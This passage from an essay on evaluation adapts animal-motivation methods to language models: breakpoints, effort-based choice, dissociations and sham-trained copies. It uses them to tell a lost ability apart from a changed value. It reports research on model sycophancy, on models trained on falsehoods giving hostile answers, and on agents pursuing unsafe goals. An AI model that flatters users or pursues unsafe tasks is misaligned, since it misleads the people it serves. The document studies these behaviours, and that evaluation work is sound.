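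Each measurement takes the same effort here, but each additional one improves accuracy less. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement has a typical error of 0.8 centimetres. The average of four has an error of 0.4, the average of 16 has 0.2, and the average of 64 has 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many measurements in total, so the effort needed for further accuracy rises steeply, as does the effort the rat needs for further rewards. The number of measurements a model takes before answering corresponds to the breakpoint.

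Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models ranked in much the same order by median number of measurements as by the study's main score for goal-directedness, which compares what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow.

The researchers used the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop, requesting the same measurement again because they had already requested it many times. They note that a count of measurements doesn't distinguish this from deliberate persistence. The same doubt applies to animals, as with the Huntington's rats. The median reduces the influence of a few runaway sessions, but it wouldn't help if a model looped in most sessions. The researchers also excluded runs that hadn't finished after a set number of steps, usually about 100, which removes loops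 but could also remove some very persistent runs.

Their other persistence test asked the model to build a tower from 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The results matched the models' goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models. But the test measured the towers' average height, so a model that stacks blocks badly could look like one that gives up easily.

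Comparing tasks is more informative about motivation. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger building task than when it was the whole task. In one session, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure each several times, and went ahead with building anyway. It evidently still knew that more measurements would help. Everitt and colleagues checked whether the larger task's longer text had degraded the models' performance and found that it did not explain the drop in measurements.

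They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash in its instructions to "really go for it". Its towers improved with this encouragement and got worse with a discouraging message. Even when encouraged, the model performed well below what its measuring ability would have allowed. This is a small effect from one model on one task, but it suggests that ability was not the only limit on how much the model measured.

### Putting a price on topics

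In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used explicit prices. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, which for Claude Opus 4 included consciousness. The other rooms had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model.

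There were ten sessions without prices, ten with entry fees and ten with payments for entry. Where fees applied, the model learned after its fourth letter that it had 200 free coins and that entering a room would now cost some of them. Where payments applied, it started with no coins and earned some each time it entered a room. These are the average numbers of letters that Opus 4 read per session, with the coins per entry in brackets:

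| | Favourite topics | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Fee for entry | 6.0 (20) | 3.5 (10) | 3.1 (10) | 4.0 (2) |
| Payment for entry | 3.6 (2) | 2.3 (10) | 1.7 (10) | 3.3 (20) |

Opus 4 read the most letters in its favourite room even when entering it cost ten times as much as entering the critical room, or earned a tenth as much. Tagliabue and Dung take this as a sign that its preference persisted under economic pressure. The incentives affected the other two models' choices more. When rooms paid for entry, Claude Sonnet 4 read 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 letters on its favourite topics, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3.

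The pressure on Opus 4 was weaker than the ratio of ten to one suggests. A single 20-coin fee for entering a room gave access to all 20 letters. Even if the model had left and paid again for every letter it read, the average session would have cost 194 of the 200 coins it received free. The averages also include the four letters it read before any fee applied, and the model read more of everything in the sessions with fees. But the favourite room's share of its reading was 43% without prices, 36% with fees and 33% with payments, so the incentives seem to have shifted its choices somewhat.

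Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend the coins. Opus 4 often misjudged its balance, and sometimes behaved as if it had run out when it had plenty left and the prompt showed the amount. A model that values coins but miscounts them may pay too much or too little, and an observer who sees only its choices will then misread its preferences.

The fees never rose, so the experiment was also not a progressive-ratio test and yields no breakpoint. Raising the fee after each visit and charging for each letter would show how much a model will give up for a topic.

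### What effort costs a model

A rat pressing a lever for food uses energy, and time it could spend on something else. A language model doesn't tire, and making one more request for a measurement uses up nothing it needs. An experimenter could require various things of a model in exchange for a reward, but it is not obvious that any of them works like lever presses.

**Tokens** are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Users pay for them, but that alone doesn't give the model a reason to use fewer. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, studied the "reasoning effort" setting, which lets users control how much computation a model spends on a task. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The models did not cut back when a task was easy. This is weak evidence about how much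 a model avoids using tokens at any one setting, because a high setting directs it to do more work. But the setting can act somewhat like methamphetamine in a progressive-ratio test, raising activity without raising the value of the goal, so a developer should hold it constant when comparing breakpoints.

A model may still avoid long outputs because of its training. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block 50 times. This tendency is the effort penalty in the earlier formula for choice. Alignment training could increase that penalty, lowering a model's breakpoint for every kind of reward, including flattery, without changing how much weight it gives to pleasing users.

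**Turns**, the separate steps in which a model acts and gets a reply, are easy to count but don't closely track token use. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at the low setting on the same tasks. A model could therefore seem more persistent when measured in turns only because it was thinking less in each one.

Delay is a burden for an animal waiting for food. A language model normally does no processing between turns, so an hour's delay can affect its choices only if the prompt mentions the delay and the model takes it into account.

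**Forgone points** are the best-supported measure of what a model will give up. Keeling and colleagues found that some models gave up points to avoid a stated pain, and did so more often as the pain increased. The number of points is also easy to raise in steps. Using points makes the test a series of choices rather than a long task, which is probably an advantage because stated stakes have affected models' choices more than the quality of their work.

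For the flattery example, a developer could offer points for a candid review of a weak essay, starting at 1 point and doubling the offer each round. The breakpoint is the largest number of points the model gives up to flatter. If it was 16 before training and is 2 afterwards, pleasing the user has become less attractive relative to points.

A lower breakpoint still has several possible explanations. In the earlier decision example, a pleased user was worth 2, praise had an 80% chance of pleasing, and a candid review was worth 1. The most the model would give up to flatter is 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6. This maximum falls to 0.2 if the worth of a pleased user drops to 1.5, but also if the worth stays at 2 and the chance of success drops to 60%, so the developer needs to measure separately how often the model's attempts succeed. A model that has come to value points more would also have a lower breakpoint,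 so the developer should check how many points it will give up for something unrelated to flattery.

### When a lost ability looks like a lower price

The risk is greater when the model must work for the reward, because a long task demands abilities that a short one doesn't. Suppose that one mistake ruins a task, and that training slightly damages a model's ability to use long stretches of earlier text, lowering its chance of completing each step correctly from 99.9% to 99%. A model that accepts only tasks it has at least an even chance of finishing would accept up to about 690 steps before training and about 68 after. Its breakpoint would fall by 90% even though its preference for the reward hadn't changed. A model that never gives up would show a similar drop, because only completed runs count toward the breakpoint.

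The check at the lowest work requirement, which worked for the mice, would miss this damage. The damaged model succeeds at a single-step task 99% of the time, and the developer would need many hundreds of trials to distinguish that from 99.9%.

Something similar probably happened to Claude Sonnet 4 in Tagliabue and Dung's building, where the fees may have made the task harder to follow as well as more expensive. The model read 9.8 letters per session from its favourite room without fees and 3.8 with them. That drop looks like a strong reaction to the price, but in the sessions with fees the model often misread its options and stalled after 5 or 10 of the 20 minutes. It also didn't understand that paying once let it stay in a room and keep reading. The software kept only the last 100 actions in the model's history, so the record of how many letters remained eventually disappeared.

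A developer can look for this kind of failure in several ways:

- Put a long stretch of irrelevant text before a request that costs very little. If the model now fails or stops, the length of the text is a problem whatever the price.
- Split the expensive task across several short conversations, each starting with an accurate summary. If the breakpoint recovers, the model was willing to pay and the long conversation was holding it back.
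- Have the model state the price, its balance and the work remaining before each decision. Displaying this information isn't enough, since Opus 4 misjudged a balance that it could see.
- Increase the reward. If the breakpoint rises, the model had not reached the limit of its ability. If it stays put, either the model has reached that limit or the larger reward means nothing to it.
- Withdraw the reward partway through and tell the model so. A model that was working for the reward should stop, while one caught in a loop will probably carry on.
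- Record how each run ends. A decision to stop, a mistake, a loop and a limit imposed by the software can all produce the same breakpoint, and only the decision to stop is direct evidence of what the model will pay.

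## Control tasks and control copies

A breakpoint is hard to interpret when the work takes skill. A control task tests that skill separately, without engaging the value under test. If training changes the target behaviour but not performance on the control task, the model's abilities are probably intact, and a change in what it favours becomes a more likely explanation. Developers, unlike pharmacologists working with rats, can also compare the trained model with copies that had other training or none.

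### Why one spared task is weak evidence

A single dissociation, with one task changed and one spared, is weak evidence because the spared task may simply be easier.

Suppose two tasks share a skill, and training damages it enough to lower the log-odds of success on both by 1. If the original model succeeds at the harder task 60% of the time, its success rate falls to 36%. If it succeeds at the easier task 98% of the time, the rate falls only to 95%. With 200 trials before training and 200 after, a three-point fall could easily be chance, and the developer might conclude that the skill was undamaged.

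Psychologists who test patients have the same problem. People with schizophrenia often have trouble recognising emotions in faces, and researchers use other face tasks to check whether the trouble is specific to emotion. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* found that scores were close to the maximum on 39% of these other tasks and 23% of the emotion tasks. Impairments looked somewhat smaller on the near-maximum tasks (0.57 standard deviations, against 0.68 on the rest), although the difference was just short of statistical significance. *The assessment of executive function abilities in healthy and neurodegenerative aging* discusses a task on which people averaged 97.8%, and notes that finding no age effect on one task doesn't show that the ability is unimpaired.

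A developer should compare the change in flattery directly with the change on the control task. If flattery falls significantly and the control score doesn't, the two falls may still be similar in size. *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* made a similar comparison in people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, who scored badly on a face test and normally on object tests. It treated the normal scores as negative evidence only, and went on to test whether the face deficit was disproportionately large.

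Another precaution is to check beforehand that the two tasks are equally sensitive. The researchers behind *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* did this for a verbal and a spatial memory task by calculating each one's discriminating power:

discriminating power = variance of the scores × reliability of the scores

A task on which everyone scores about the same has little variance, so it can't reveal much of a change. The variance was 33 on the verbal task and 49 on the spatial task. The researchers accepted the two tasks as equivalent because the difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence of equivalence when one variance is nearly 50% larger than the other.

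A double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, is harder to explain away. It requires two treatments, one that impairs performance on task A more than on task B, and another that does the reverse. If A were merely the harder task, both treatments should impair performance on it more.

*Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing* (1998) reports a pattern of this kind in rats that had to press a lever 1, 4, 16 or 64 times for each pellet. The researchers used a toxin to deplete dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that helps turn motivation into movement. These rats pressed normally when one press earned a pellet, but did worse the more presses each pellet took. In another experiment, rats had free food for 24 hours before the test, which cut pressing by roughly 50% to 60% at all four requirements. Free food therefore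 reduced pressing more than the toxin did when a pellet took one press, and less when it took 64, so the toxin didn't just take away the rats' appetite.

The crossed pattern shows that the two treatments act differently, but it doesn't show what the toxin did. The toxin impaired performance most on the schedules where healthy rats pressed fastest, so perhaps it limited how fast a rat could press. To test that, the researchers needed to give the rats another way to eat.

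### Pellets for work or chow for free

*The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation* (Salamone and Correa, 2024) reviews three decades of experiments in which rats choose between two foods. Pressing a lever five times earns a pellet they like, while ordinary laboratory chow, which they like less, is freely available on the chamber floor. *The Novel Atypical Dopamine Uptake Inhibitor (S)-CE-123 Partially Reverses the Effort-Related Effects* describes a typical version. The rats practised for five weeks with the lever alone and five more with the chow present. After each half-hour session, the experimenters weighed the leftover chow, including spillage, to calculate how much the rats had eaten.

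Undrugged rats get most of their food from the lever and eat little chow. Low doses of dopamine blockers move them to the chow, whereas treatments that reduce appetite have a different effect:

| Treatment | Lever pressing | Chow eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine blocker, low dose | Falls | Rises |
| Food before the session | Falls | Falls |
| Appetite-suppressing drug | Falls | Falls |

The drugged rats were evidently still hungry, and their tastes hadn't changed, because rats on the same doses ate as much as usual and had the usual preference when both foods were freely available.

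They could also still press. In the 1998 paper, dopamine-depleted rats had chow in the chamber only on alternate days. On days with chow, they pressed much less than healthy rats. On days without it, they pressed almost normally, although the most severely depleted rats were slightly slower. A physical limit should have reduced their pressing on both kinds of day.

Salamone's laboratory also built a version in a T-shaped maze. One arm held four pellets behind a barrier 44 centimetres high, and the other held two pellets and no barrier. Healthy rats usually climbed. Rats with blocked or depleted dopamine more often settled for the two pellets. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* lists the checks on this result, each of which changed one feature of the maze:

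- With no barrier, the treated rats still chose four pellets over two, so they remembered which arm was better and wanted the larger meal.
- With four pellets behind the barrier and nothing in the other arm, they climbed.
- With a barrier in both arms, mice on the dopamine blocker haloperidol still went for the larger reward.

These are unusually good control tasks because the animal makes the same movements in the same maze for the same food as in the original task.

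The rise in chow eating is less dependable than the fall in lever pressing. Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012), in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, gave 32 rats a choice between free chow and a lever that required one more press per pellet after every 15 pellets. The highest dose of haloperidol cut pressing, but the rats ate about as much chow as before. This still differed from a loss of appetite, since food beforehand and an appetite suppressant each reduced chow eating. Rats that normally pressed a lot tended to eat more chow on haloperidol, but chance may account for some of that increase. A rat that happened to press a lot on the comparison day probably ate little chow that day, and would be likely to eat more on any other day.

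A move to the chow also doesn't show why the work became less attractive. In a 1994 experiment, rats given the sedative pentobarbital pressed less and ate more chow, as rats given dopamine blockers did. A drowsy rat might well choose the easier meal. Salamone and Correa conclude that dopamine blockers leave the value of food intact and change how the animal allocates its effort. They allow that the drug may make the work seem more demanding, or make the animal see itself as less able to do it. In the earlier formula for choice, the weight on food, u, stays the same and the effort cost, c, goes up. Either reluctance or a partial loss of ability could raise c.

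### Tasks that a movement problem should spoil

Beninger instead asked whether the same drugs interfere with learning from reward or only with performance. Several of the designs in his review give a drugged animal a task it should do badly if the drug impairs its movement.

In one experiment, rats can avoid a mild electric shock by running to the safe side of a box in time. Rats on a dopamine blocker fail to learn this, but they run readily once the shock begins. The drug might simply make it hard to start moving without the push of a shock. To test this, Beninger and his colleagues trained rats before giving them the dopamine blocker pimozide. In their first session on the drug, these rats still ran before the shock began. They stopped doing so only gradually, over repeated sessions.

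Another design tests whether drugged rats slow down because pressing has become unpleasant. Franklin and McCoy taught rats to press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain, with two signals marking the periods when the lever worked. On pimozide, the rats pressed at a high rate when the first signal came on, then slowed down. When the other signal came on, they started pressing the same lever again, then slowed down again. Rats that had learned to dislike pressing would have had no reason to restart, and tired rats should have found it difficult. Control groups ruled out the possibility that a new signal simply made the rats more alert.

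Beninger and Freedman got a similar result with 12 rats that worked for brain stimulation by pressing a lever or running in a wheel. On pimozide, the rats pressed more in the second 15 minutes if they had spent the first 15 running rather than pressing. This result alone could mean that the muscles used for pressing were tired, but that is less likely given that Franklin and McCoy's rats used one lever throughout.

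One design in the review tests whether a dopamine blocker weakens a stimulant's rewarding effect or impairs movement, two explanations that predict opposite results. Animals that can inject themselves with the stimulant press a lever more often as the solution gets weaker, until it is so weak that they give up. A low dose of the blocker should therefore make them press more if it weakens the reward, and less if it impairs movement. The animals pressed more, which supports the reward explanation.

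Beninger concluded that dopamine contributes to learning from reward, and Salamone found that drugged rats still value food. These results are compatible because an animal can want a meal now and still fail to learn from getting it.

### Benchmarks as control tasks

Developers usually check for lost abilities with general benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they also use to compare models. Two studies from 2026 show how this works.

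Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, tried to make models rate biological solutions to engineering problems more highly. They asked models to estimate the chance of success for six sources of ideas, three biological and three synthetic. For example, the sources for one question about light, strong materials included the structure of a mantis shrimp's club (biological) and computer simulation (synthetic). The score is the average estimate for the biological sources minus the average for the synthetic ones. After further training on scientific papers about biological problem-solving, the score of a small Llama model rose from −0.141 to −0.009, and that of a small Qwen model rose from −0.111 to −0.057. On five benchmarks of exam knowledge, science questions and common sense, both models stayed within 2.5 points of their original results. Northen and Wang concluded that the training had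 changed the models' disposition without degrading their capabilities, though they acknowledge that it may have had subtle effects on abilities they didn't measure.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained models to state falsehoods, for example that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. They found that this could make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Since a damaged model can look misaligned on almost any test, they also checked the abilities of models trained on two of the false facts. Scores on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, stayed within about one point of the original model's, so lost knowledge is a poor explanation for the bad answers. But the training did some damage, since scores for following instructions were five to eight points lower than those of a copy trained on the true version of the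 same fact.

The benchmarks in both studies can detect broad damage, but they are much less useful for showing that a particular skill has survived. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions depend on a skill, and the model loses that skill entirely, so its score on those questions falls from 80% to the 25% it would get by guessing. The overall score would drop by 1.1 points, or about 13 more wrong answers on the 1,140 MMLU questions that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used. A developer could easily attribute that drop to noise. A benchmark of exam questions may contain no items that require inferring what a user hopes for. Benchmarks also failed to detect the damage when Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 weights.

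The score in Northen and Wang's study consists of estimated chances of success, so it measures a belief at least as much as a value. A model that has just read several million words about successful biological designs may have learned that such designs work more often than it had assumed. General knowledge benchmarks can't distinguish that from a new preference for biology. A closer control would be to ask the model for the same kind of estimate about engineering projects with known results, and check whether it had become more accurate or just more favourable to biology.

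Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did use one control much closer to their target. After training on wrong answers to mathematics and trivia questions, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions of the same kind. But when it got the same questions in multiple-choice form, it still gave the true answers a higher probability than the false ones, so its knowledge was at least partly intact. A measure based on the model's internal activity was less reassuring, because true and false answers had become harder to tell apart. Still, testing the same knowledge in another form is far more informative here than a general exam.

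### A matched control for flattery

Flattery takes two skills, reading the user and writing a reply that pleases them. To tell whether the fall from 40% to 13% is a value shift, a developer needs a control task for each skill.

Some evidence suggests that models register a user's opinion and form an answer in separate steps. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined models that answered factual questions correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. Information about the opinion reached the end of the prompt several processing layers before the model retrieved its answer. Training could in principle change either step without changing the other. But these users stated their opinions openly, and the process may differ when the model has to infer a user's hope from a passing phrase.

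For the reading test, the developer can ask the direct question suggested earlier, which is what the user believes and hopes to hear in each conversation from the flattery test. The developer wrote the conversations, so they already know the right answers.

In the writing test, the model gets the same essay and writes a scene from a play in which a reviewer tries to please the author. The stage directions state what the author hopes to hear, so a model that is bad at guessing what users want to hear isn't at a disadvantage. Flattery on stage can be much cruder than flattery that works on a real person. The judges should therefore see only the reviewer's lines, mixed in with flattering replies from the original model's ordinary conversations, and rate them all by the same standard.

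Neither test should be too easy. Suppose the developer picks conversations on which the original model scores 80% on both, the same as its success rate when it attempted flattery. Lost skill could explain the whole fall in flattery only if that success rate dropped to 26%. The clearest outcomes after training would be:

| Names the user's hope | Flatters well in the play | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
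| 80% | 80% | Both skills are intact, so a value shift is likelier, though a rule against flattering real users would look the same |
| 26% | 80% | The model has become worse at reading users |
| 80% | 26% | The model has become worse at writing pleasing replies, or has a rule against flattery that extends to fiction |
| 26% | 26% | The model has lost both skills, or isn't doing its best on either test |

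Real results will probably fall in between. Suppose the score for naming the user's hope drops from 80% to 60%, the score for the play doesn't change, and the model can please only users whose hopes it identifies correctly. This partial loss of skill would then lower the flattery rate from 40% to about 30%. The rest of the fall, from 30% to 13%, needs another explanation.

A model that passes both tests may still have lost the habit of looking for hints. A further test, modelled on the free chow, partly checks for this. The developer states the user's hope in the prompt, supplies two finished reviews, one flattering and one candid, and asks the model to send one of them. Flattering the user now takes almost no skill or effort. If the model sends the flattering review about as often as the original model does, it still favours pleasing the user, and some step in producing a flattering reply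 has become harder, become less habitual or come to require more effort. If it sends the candid one, a value shift becomes more likely. The result would be misleading if the model follows a rule that forbids writing flattery but not passing it on, so the developer should also vary the wording of the request.

The developer should also check that the change is specific to the user, because a model that has become harsher will praise everyone's essays less. *BASIL* (2025) compares responses to the same prediction when it comes from an unspecified person and when it comes from "I". A version for essays would attribute the same text to a stranger or to the user. If training has reduced flattery specifically, the extra praise for the user's essay should shrink while praise for the stranger's stays the same. *BASIL* expects some sycophancy even towards the unspecified person, since mentioning only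 one opinion hints that the user shares it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) avoids this by removing the opinion and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. It counts an answer as sycophantic only if the stated belief changed it, so agreement that the model would have given anyway doesn't count.

Beninger's work with self-injecting animals suggests another test, in which a value shift and a lost skill predict opposite results. Sometimes the most useful candid reply is to name the user's hope and correct it. For example, when a user has only hinted at a deadline, the model might say that the essay isn't ready to submit tomorrow. Because this requires reading the user, a model should do it more often if it has come to care more about accuracy, and less often if it has become worse at reading users. If these corrections become more common while flattery becomes rarer, lost skill is a poor explanation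 for the change.

### Untrained and sham-trained copies

All these tests compare the model after training with a control, and the choice of control affects what the result means. The untrained copy is the same model before the training under study. The developer runs both on the same prompts, with the same settings and grader. The difference between their results is the total effect of the training.

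Some of that effect may have nothing to do with flattery. Any further training can shift a model's tone, shorten its replies or erode abilities that the training data doesn't exercise. To measure this, the developer makes a sham-trained copy, which is trained for just as long on data that doesn't target the value. In the flattery example, the sham training could use the same conversations and the same number of comparisons, but the judges would favour British spelling over American rather than candour over praise.

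Suppose the untrained copy flatters in 40% of conversations, the sham-trained copy in 33% and the trained model in 13%. The total fall is 1.5 in log-odds. Sham training on spelling produced 0.3 of it, and the preference for candour explains the remaining 1.2. The control tasks need the same comparison. If the trained model names users' hopes less often than the untrained copy does, but just as often as the sham-trained copy, the damage comes from further training in general. That damage is still real and may have reduced flattery, so the developer shouldn't ignore it after subtracting it.

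Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used sham-trained copies of roughly this kind. For each false fact, they wrote a matching dataset that stated the true one, with the same questions and range of instructions about length and style. The copies trained on true facts gave bad answers at the same rate as the original model, so the falsehoods caused the bad behaviour, not the extra training alone. Training on either version also lowered instruction-following scores, so comparing only with the untrained copy would have overstated how much of that loss the falsehoods caused.

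Equal amounts of training don't always change a model equally. A model that already knows how Britain voted has little to learn from correct answers about the vote, whereas false answers conflict with what it knows. The extra five to eight points could come from the falsehood or just from the larger change to the model. A developer could reduce this problem by training the sham copy until its outputs differ from the original's about as much as the trained model's do. Assigning the judges' preferences at random would make a poor sham, because the comparisons would contradict each other and might hardly change the model.

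Northen and Wang compared their trained models only with the untrained ones, but their results suggest that a sham-trained copy could have been useful. After the first 200 steps of training, the Llama model's score moved between −0.052 and +0.063 with no clear trend. The other model's total shift was 0.054, so it would help to know how much the score varies when the training has nothing to do with biology. The final score also differed with the format of the data. It was +0.102 after training on questions and answers alone and −0.008 after training on plain text. Copies trained on questions and answers about, say, medieval history would show whether the format raises the score by itself.

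Pharmacologists can only approximate such copies. Their nearest equivalent to sham training is a vehicle injection, which contains the liquid that carries the drug but not the drug itself, so the animal gets the same handling and injection. In the haloperidol experiment by Randall and colleagues, every rat received the vehicle and three doses of the drug in random order, one treatment a week, after a practice injection the week before testing began. This avoids comparing different rats, but a rat in its fourth week has had more practice than in its first and has already had the drug. When the treatment is permanent, as with the toxin that depletes dopamine, experimenters can't switch back and forth between treatments, so they usually compare separate groups, whose members differ from the start.

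The choice of comparison can decide whether a result is statistically significant. In *Inhibition of Catechol-O-methyltransferase Does Not Alter Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, haloperidol made 16 mice work less for strawberry milk. They ate more chow than after a vehicle injection, but the increase wasn't significant (p = 0.11). When the researchers adjusted each mouse's figures for how much it ate in sessions with no injection, the increase became significant (p = 0.04).

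Copies of a model start with identical weights, and neither practice nor an earlier treatment carries over from one test to the next. A developer can also repeat each kind of training several times, with the data in a different order, to see how much the results vary by chance. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report ability tests from a single run of each kind of training, so the size of the loss in instruction-following is uncertain. Copies that only read the training material in their prompts help with test recognition, which is a separate problem.

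Another useful copy is one that the developer has deliberately damaged. If the trained model still names users' hopes 80% of the time, a sceptic can say that the question is too easy to reveal a loss of skill. To check this, the developer can weaken the skill in a copy and ask it the same question. Training the copy on wrong answers would be a bad way to do this, because the model in *Knowingly Wrong* learned to write wrong answers while still favouring the right ones in multiple choice. Setting weights to zero, as Shapira and colleagues did, is more promising, provided that the developer chooses weights that matter for inferring users' hopes. If the damaged copy flatters less and also scores much lower on the question, the question is sensitive enough to detect a loss of that size. If the damage reduces the score more than it reduces flattery, while the alignment training does the reverse,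 the developer has a double dissociation, and the difficulty of the question can't explain both results.

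## Unused ability and lost ability

Control tasks can show that a skill has survived training, but the model may still seldom use it. To measure how much of its ability a model uses, researchers compare its actual performance with an estimate of how well it could perform using its full ability.

### The goal-directedness score

Everitt and colleagues, whose block-measuring task appeared earlier as a test of persistence, designed that task as one part of such a comparison. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

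goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (ceiling − random return)

- The actual return is the model's average result on the whole task.
- The random return is the average result of choosing actions at random.
- The ceiling is the average result to expect if the model made full use of its measured abilities.

A score of 1 means that the model performs as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

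Suppose that random choices earn 10 points, the ceiling is 18 and the model earns 14. Its score is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. After training it earns only 12, and the score depends on what has happened to the ceiling:

| | Ceiling | Actual return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 | 14 | 0.5 |
| After: less use of the same ability | 18 | 12 | 0.25 |
| After: the same use of less ability | 14 | 12 | 0.5 |
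| After: some of each | 16 | 12 | 0.33 |

In the flattery example, the random return is about zero, because random text almost never flatters, and the ceiling is the success rate per attempt. The score is therefore the share of conversations in which the model attempts flattery. It falls from 0.5 to 0.16 if the model only attempts flattery less often, and stays at 0.5 if only its skill has changed. However, Everitt and colleagues measured only goals stated in the prompt, whereas nobody asks the model in this example to flatter.

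### From subtasks to a ceiling

Estimating the best a model can do on a task is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones, tested the model on those, and simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in the smaller tests.

In the information-gathering task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The subtask is to estimate the height of one block. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. The simulation draws errors at random from the model's record on the subtask and adds them to the true heights. If the estimates are 7.2, 7.0 and 9.2, the simulated model picks the wrong pair and builds a tower of 15 centimetres instead of 17. The ceiling is the average tower height over 10,000 such draws. The random return is the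 result of picking two blocks at random.

The other three tasks involve building two towers of nearly equal height:

- For the cognitive-effort task, the model knows the heights and only has to name an arrangement. The subtasks are to think of arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best.
- The planning task also requires the model to build the towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
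- The combined task adds the measuring.

Everitt and colleagues ran each of the eight models 30 times on every task and subtask, for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Neither did the planning task perfectly, but both had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole planning task, so they had lower goal-directedness scores, a difference that a table of raw results would not show.

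The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But all four tasks use the same toy world, and the newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but dropped them because they often made up the environment's replies.

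### When the ceiling is wrong

The method works only if the model does its best on the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask needs less goal-directedness than a long task, and the models did take more measurements when measuring was the whole job. This shows that the models put more effort into the subtask, though they may still not have done their best.

Suppose training makes a model less thorough at everything without damaging any skill. Its subtask results get worse, and the simulated ceiling drops from 18 to 14. The score stays at 0.5, and the developer concludes that the model has lost ability when it has only become less inclined to use it.

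The opposite error is also possible. A model that can do every subtask but doesn't see how they fit together will score low for lack of planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The score is also unreliable when a model can barely do the task. If the ceiling is 10.5 and the random return is 10, a change of 0.25 in the actual return moves the score by 0.5. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a related objection to definitions that compare behaviour with the best achievable. For a mouse that can't reach any cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants the cheese.

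### Other ways to separate use from ability

An evaluator can sometimes observe attempts directly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests agents that operate a computer, on tasks where the right course is often to stop because the goal is unsafe or makes no sense. It records how often an agent sets out to pursue the goal anyway and how often it completes the undesirable task:

| Agent | Set out to do it | Completed it |
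|---|---|---|
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |

The two small models attempted these tasks more often than the larger agent but also failed more often partway through, so counting only completed tasks makes them look safest. Training such a model to be more capable could make it more dangerous without changing what it tries to do.

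Another approach infers ability from the pattern of successes and failures, with no separate subtasks. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) studied 68 artificial agents that had competed to find rewards in a simulated arena. They labelled each of 69 tasks with its demands, such as how far away and how small the reward was. They then used a statistical model to estimate each agent's navigation skill, eyesight, bias towards left or right, and noise level. An agent that fails mainly when the reward is tiny probably has poor eyesight, while one that fails mainly when the reward is on the left probably has a bias.

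A developer could label conversations by how hard it is to tell what the user hopes to hear. A model that has become worse at reading users should flatter less mainly in the hard cases. If it has instead become less inclined to please them, it should also flatter less when users openly state their hopes. Reduced willingness to make an effort would be difficult to distinguish from lost ability, because it too would affect the hard cases most.

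Researchers have also looked for the relevant knowledge inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. It took more wrong steps on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers could use the model's internal activity to recover a rough map of where it and the goal were, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. If a step is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's map, the model was mistaken about the grid, so the step isn't evidence that it pursued the goal less strongly.

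Other mistakes looked more like distraction. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. The model could evidently use keys, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the detours.

### "Want" and "able" in models' own reports

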